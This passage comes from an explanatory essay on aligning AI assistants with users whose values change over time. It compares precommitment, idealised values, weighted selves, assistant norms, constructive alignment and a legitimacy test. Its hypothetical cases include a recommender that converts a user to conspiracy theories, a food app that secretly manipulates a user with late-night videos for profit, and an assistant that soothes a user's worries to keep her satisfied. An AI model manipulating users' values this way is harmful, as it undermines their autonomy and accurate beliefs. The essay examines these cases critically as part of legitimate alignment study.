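An instruction that a person can never cancel would give her earlier self permanent control. The case for obeying it also weakens with time. If the instruction limits what she eats and she wants to cancel it a week later, she has probably just become hungry, but 20 years later she may have had good reasons to reconsider how she wants to live.

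A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise. If cancelling the instruction took two days, Alice couldn't cancel it just because she was briefly hungry, but she still could if her values had changed. The delay wouldn't help if the temptation lasted for months or if the assistant had been influencing her throughout. Someone would also have to decide how long the delay should be, and so how much to inconvenience the later Alice for the sake of the earlier one.

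### Informed and idealised values

Another approach is to serve the values Alice would have if she knew more and had thought harder. This works well when her earlier and later selves disagree only because one of them is mistaken. If she wants fast food because she wrongly believes she has recovered, the assistant can tell her that she hasn't.

Reflection can also remove a conflict. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. At first, each thinks that a larger share for one means a loss for the other. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want. Similarly, Alice's earlier self may have wanted to avoid another stay in hospital, while her later self mainly wants to eat out with her friends. A restaurant with a few healthier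 dishes might satisfy both.

London and Mohseni prove that, under quite general conditions, refining one's values before acting has positive expected utility. Suppose Alice rates "eating out" at 5 because she has not distinguished between eating a burger and having company. If she then realises that a lighter meal with company is worth 8 to her and a burger alone only 2, she can choose the first. She can expect to gain from working this out even before she knows which she will prefer.

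But the theorem applies to people who specify more precisely what they already value. London and Mohseni distinguish this from transformative experiences, which can change a person in other ways. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would add that if Alice now cares more about pleasure than about a long life, neither her old values nor her new ones need be better informed.

More ambitious proposals aim to serve an idealised version of the person. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed serving what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The appeal is that these wishes would not need correcting for ignorance or haste. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can turn a real person into this idealised self and ask her what she wants. Designers would have to guess, and they could easily mistake their own values for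 her idealised ones. She may also have several possible idealised selves, if her conclusions depended on which arguments she met first.

### Weighing past and future selves

Perhaps no single version of a person should decide. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats choosing for a changing self as a problem of combining the values of past, present and future selves, much as a group combines the values of its members. In its simplest form, this means choosing the policy with the highest

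Σ (weight of each self) × (how that self rates the whole policy)

An advantage of this approach is that a large loss to one self can outweigh a small gain to another, whichever self is in charge at the time. It also gives Alice a reason to consider the person she will be in 20 years, who can't yet speak for herself.

In Bob's case, the system's choice depends on how much weight each of his selves gets. Over ten steps, his original self would rate constant exposure at −1,000 and no exposure at 100, while his conspiracy-theorist self would rate them at 1,000 and −1,000. With equal weights, constant exposure scores 0 and no exposure scores −450, so the system chooses constant exposure and converts him. Preventing this requires giving his original self about 65% of the weight. The trainer stops nudging Diana at the same weighting, so protecting Bob while still nudging Diana requires different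 weights for the two of them.

It is also unclear which selves should count. Bob's conspiracy-theorist self may never exist unless the system creates it. If the system counts only selves that come to exist, it can improve its score by creating selves that are easy to please. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises a more basic objection, that dividing a person into moments ignores what makes her one person. Alice's earlier instruction was part of a plan for her own life, so it has a claim to be obeyed that a friend's request to refuse her orders would not have.

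### The norms of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems meet the standards of their role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. A general-purpose assistant should therefore act as a good assistant would. It admits when it is unsure what a user wants, and it helps her make hard choices without claiming to know which option is best. It can put her values ahead of her immediate requests. It lets those values grow without manipulating or restricting them, and it refuses to harm other people for her.

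People already help others who have changed their minds, and they do it without a theory of which of a person's values count. A good human assistant might remind Alice of her earlier instruction, ask what has changed, and order the food if her answer made sense. Developers can train for this kind of help using raters' judgments, because raters who judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless are mostly applying a standard for good assistance, not reporting what they personally want.

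These standards can conflict. Putting Alice's values before her immediate requests is a reason to refuse the order, but respecting her autonomy is a reason to place it. To apply the ban on manipulation, someone must also decide which influences count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* leaves such questions to negotiation among the people a system affects. Negotiation could produce a rule that most people accept, but Alice might be in the minority who would have chosen a different one.

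### Governing how values develop

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that any system people use for long will affect what they want, so designers should govern this influence rather than try to eliminate it. They call their approach constructive alignment. A system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being under five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The system must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
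- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, she must not strongly wish that things had gone differently in some way that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a reference policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The factual beliefs behind her preferences must not become less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

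The fourth constraint helps explain why Bob and Diana seem different. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob makes his beliefs less accurate, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. The constraint also rules out telling Alice that her diet is safe when it isn't. The ratings leave out these facts about how the influence works.

Designers would still have to decide a lot before applying the third constraint. Suppose Ruth's weight on animal welfare would be 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 over three months without her food app, and is 0.22, 0.26 and 0.30 with it. The gaps are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, a total of 0.15. If the limits were 0.06 for any month and 0.20 for the total, the app would break the monthly limit in the third month. If the app then had no further effect on her but the gap stayed at 0.08, the total would reach 0.23 in the fourth month and break its limit too.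 Over a long period, a fixed limit on the total therefore rules out even small lasting changes, including good ones.

Reflective endorsement shares a weakness with final reward, because a fully converted Bob would approve of the change in hindsight, so the other constraints have to protect him. If a system changed what someone enjoyed without giving her false beliefs, the limit on influence might be the only constraint that prevents this.

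Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often, but they don't claim to offer a finished replacement, and they leave the limits, measures and reference policy open. They suggest that for an educational system, a human tutor might be a better point of comparison than doing nothing. They also accept that comparing a system against no intervention works badly when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Designers then have to decide which changes count as improvements.

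### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Ammann looks at how a person's values changed instead of whether the new values are good, which is difficult to judge because the person's standards have changed along with them. Ammann provisionally tests a change by asking how far the person directed it herself and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

Three hypothetical people come to love jazz. The first suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts. The second joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. The third watches what a recommender system suggests until she is obsessed. Ammann considers the first change legitimate and the second illegitimate, although both end in the same taste. The third case is in between, because nobody forced her but the system may have weakened her ability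 to reflect and stop.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann concludes from this distinction that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones.

Ruth's move away from meat passes the test if she read about pig farming because she was curious, thought about it for some months and kept an exception for her mother's cooking. In that case, she chose what to read and could have stopped at any point, so the app should update its estimate of what she values. If it kept recommending burgers because she used to love them, it might prevent a change she was making for herself.

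Now suppose the app earns more from vegetarian dishes, so it hides the meat dishes and shows Ruth upsetting farm videos late at night, when she is tired. She might reach the same view of animals, and everything in the videos might be true. But she didn't choose the process, and she couldn't easily resist a campaign she knew nothing about. If the app had openly offered to show her where its meat came from and let her turn the videos off, the same videos would be much easier to defend.

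The test also helps with Alice. If she reconsidered her diet on her own, the assistant has good reason to follow her new values. But it shouldn't treat her new contentment as permission if it soothed away her worries to keep her satisfied.

Being free to stop does little to protect a person who doesn't notice what is happening. In the ten-minute chatbot experiment described earlier, people's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far their answers had shifted. A person may also lose the wish to stop as her values change, so it is not enough that Ruth carried on. We would want to know whether she could have stopped early on, when she might still have wanted to.

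People sometimes rightly choose changes that they can't halt. Becoming a parent can transform someone's values, and she can't undo it if she dislikes who she is becoming. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes rule out changes that people would have welcomed, but considers it riskier not to insist. A less strict test might allow irreversible changes that a person chose freely with a fair idea of the risks, but parents often say they couldn't have imagined what parenthood would be like.

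### Factual and ethical disagreements

People who disagree about what Alice's assistant should do may disagree about the facts, about ethics or about both:

| Issue | Factual question | Ethical question |
|---|---|---|
| Her second request | Have her values changed, or is she tempted or better informed? | If her values have changed, may her earlier self still bind her? |
| Reflection | Would more information or thought change her mind? | Should the view she would reach override what she wants now? |
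| Earlier and later selves | How strongly will she hold each set of values, and for how long? | How much should each count? |
| The assistant's influence | What would she have come to want without it? | How much influence is acceptable, and compared with what? |
| Legitimacy | Did she know about the influence, and could she have stopped it? | How much control must she have had for her new values to count? |

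Some of the factual questions are hard to answer because nobody can observe the same Alice both with and without the assistant. A developer could withhold a feature from randomly chosen users and measure its average effect on what people want, but this wouldn't show whether the feature had changed Alice in particular.

The ethical questions would remain even if all the factual ones were answered. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system knew every reward function a person could have and how each action would change her, yet every objective they tried had serious drawbacks.

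One response is to let Alice answer the ethical questions for herself. The assistant could ask how long her instructions should last, which kinds of influence she will accept and what would count as a real change of mind. Her answers would deserve a lot of weight, especially if she gave similar ones at different times. But her views on these questions could change too, and then the assistant would again have to decide which version of her to follow.
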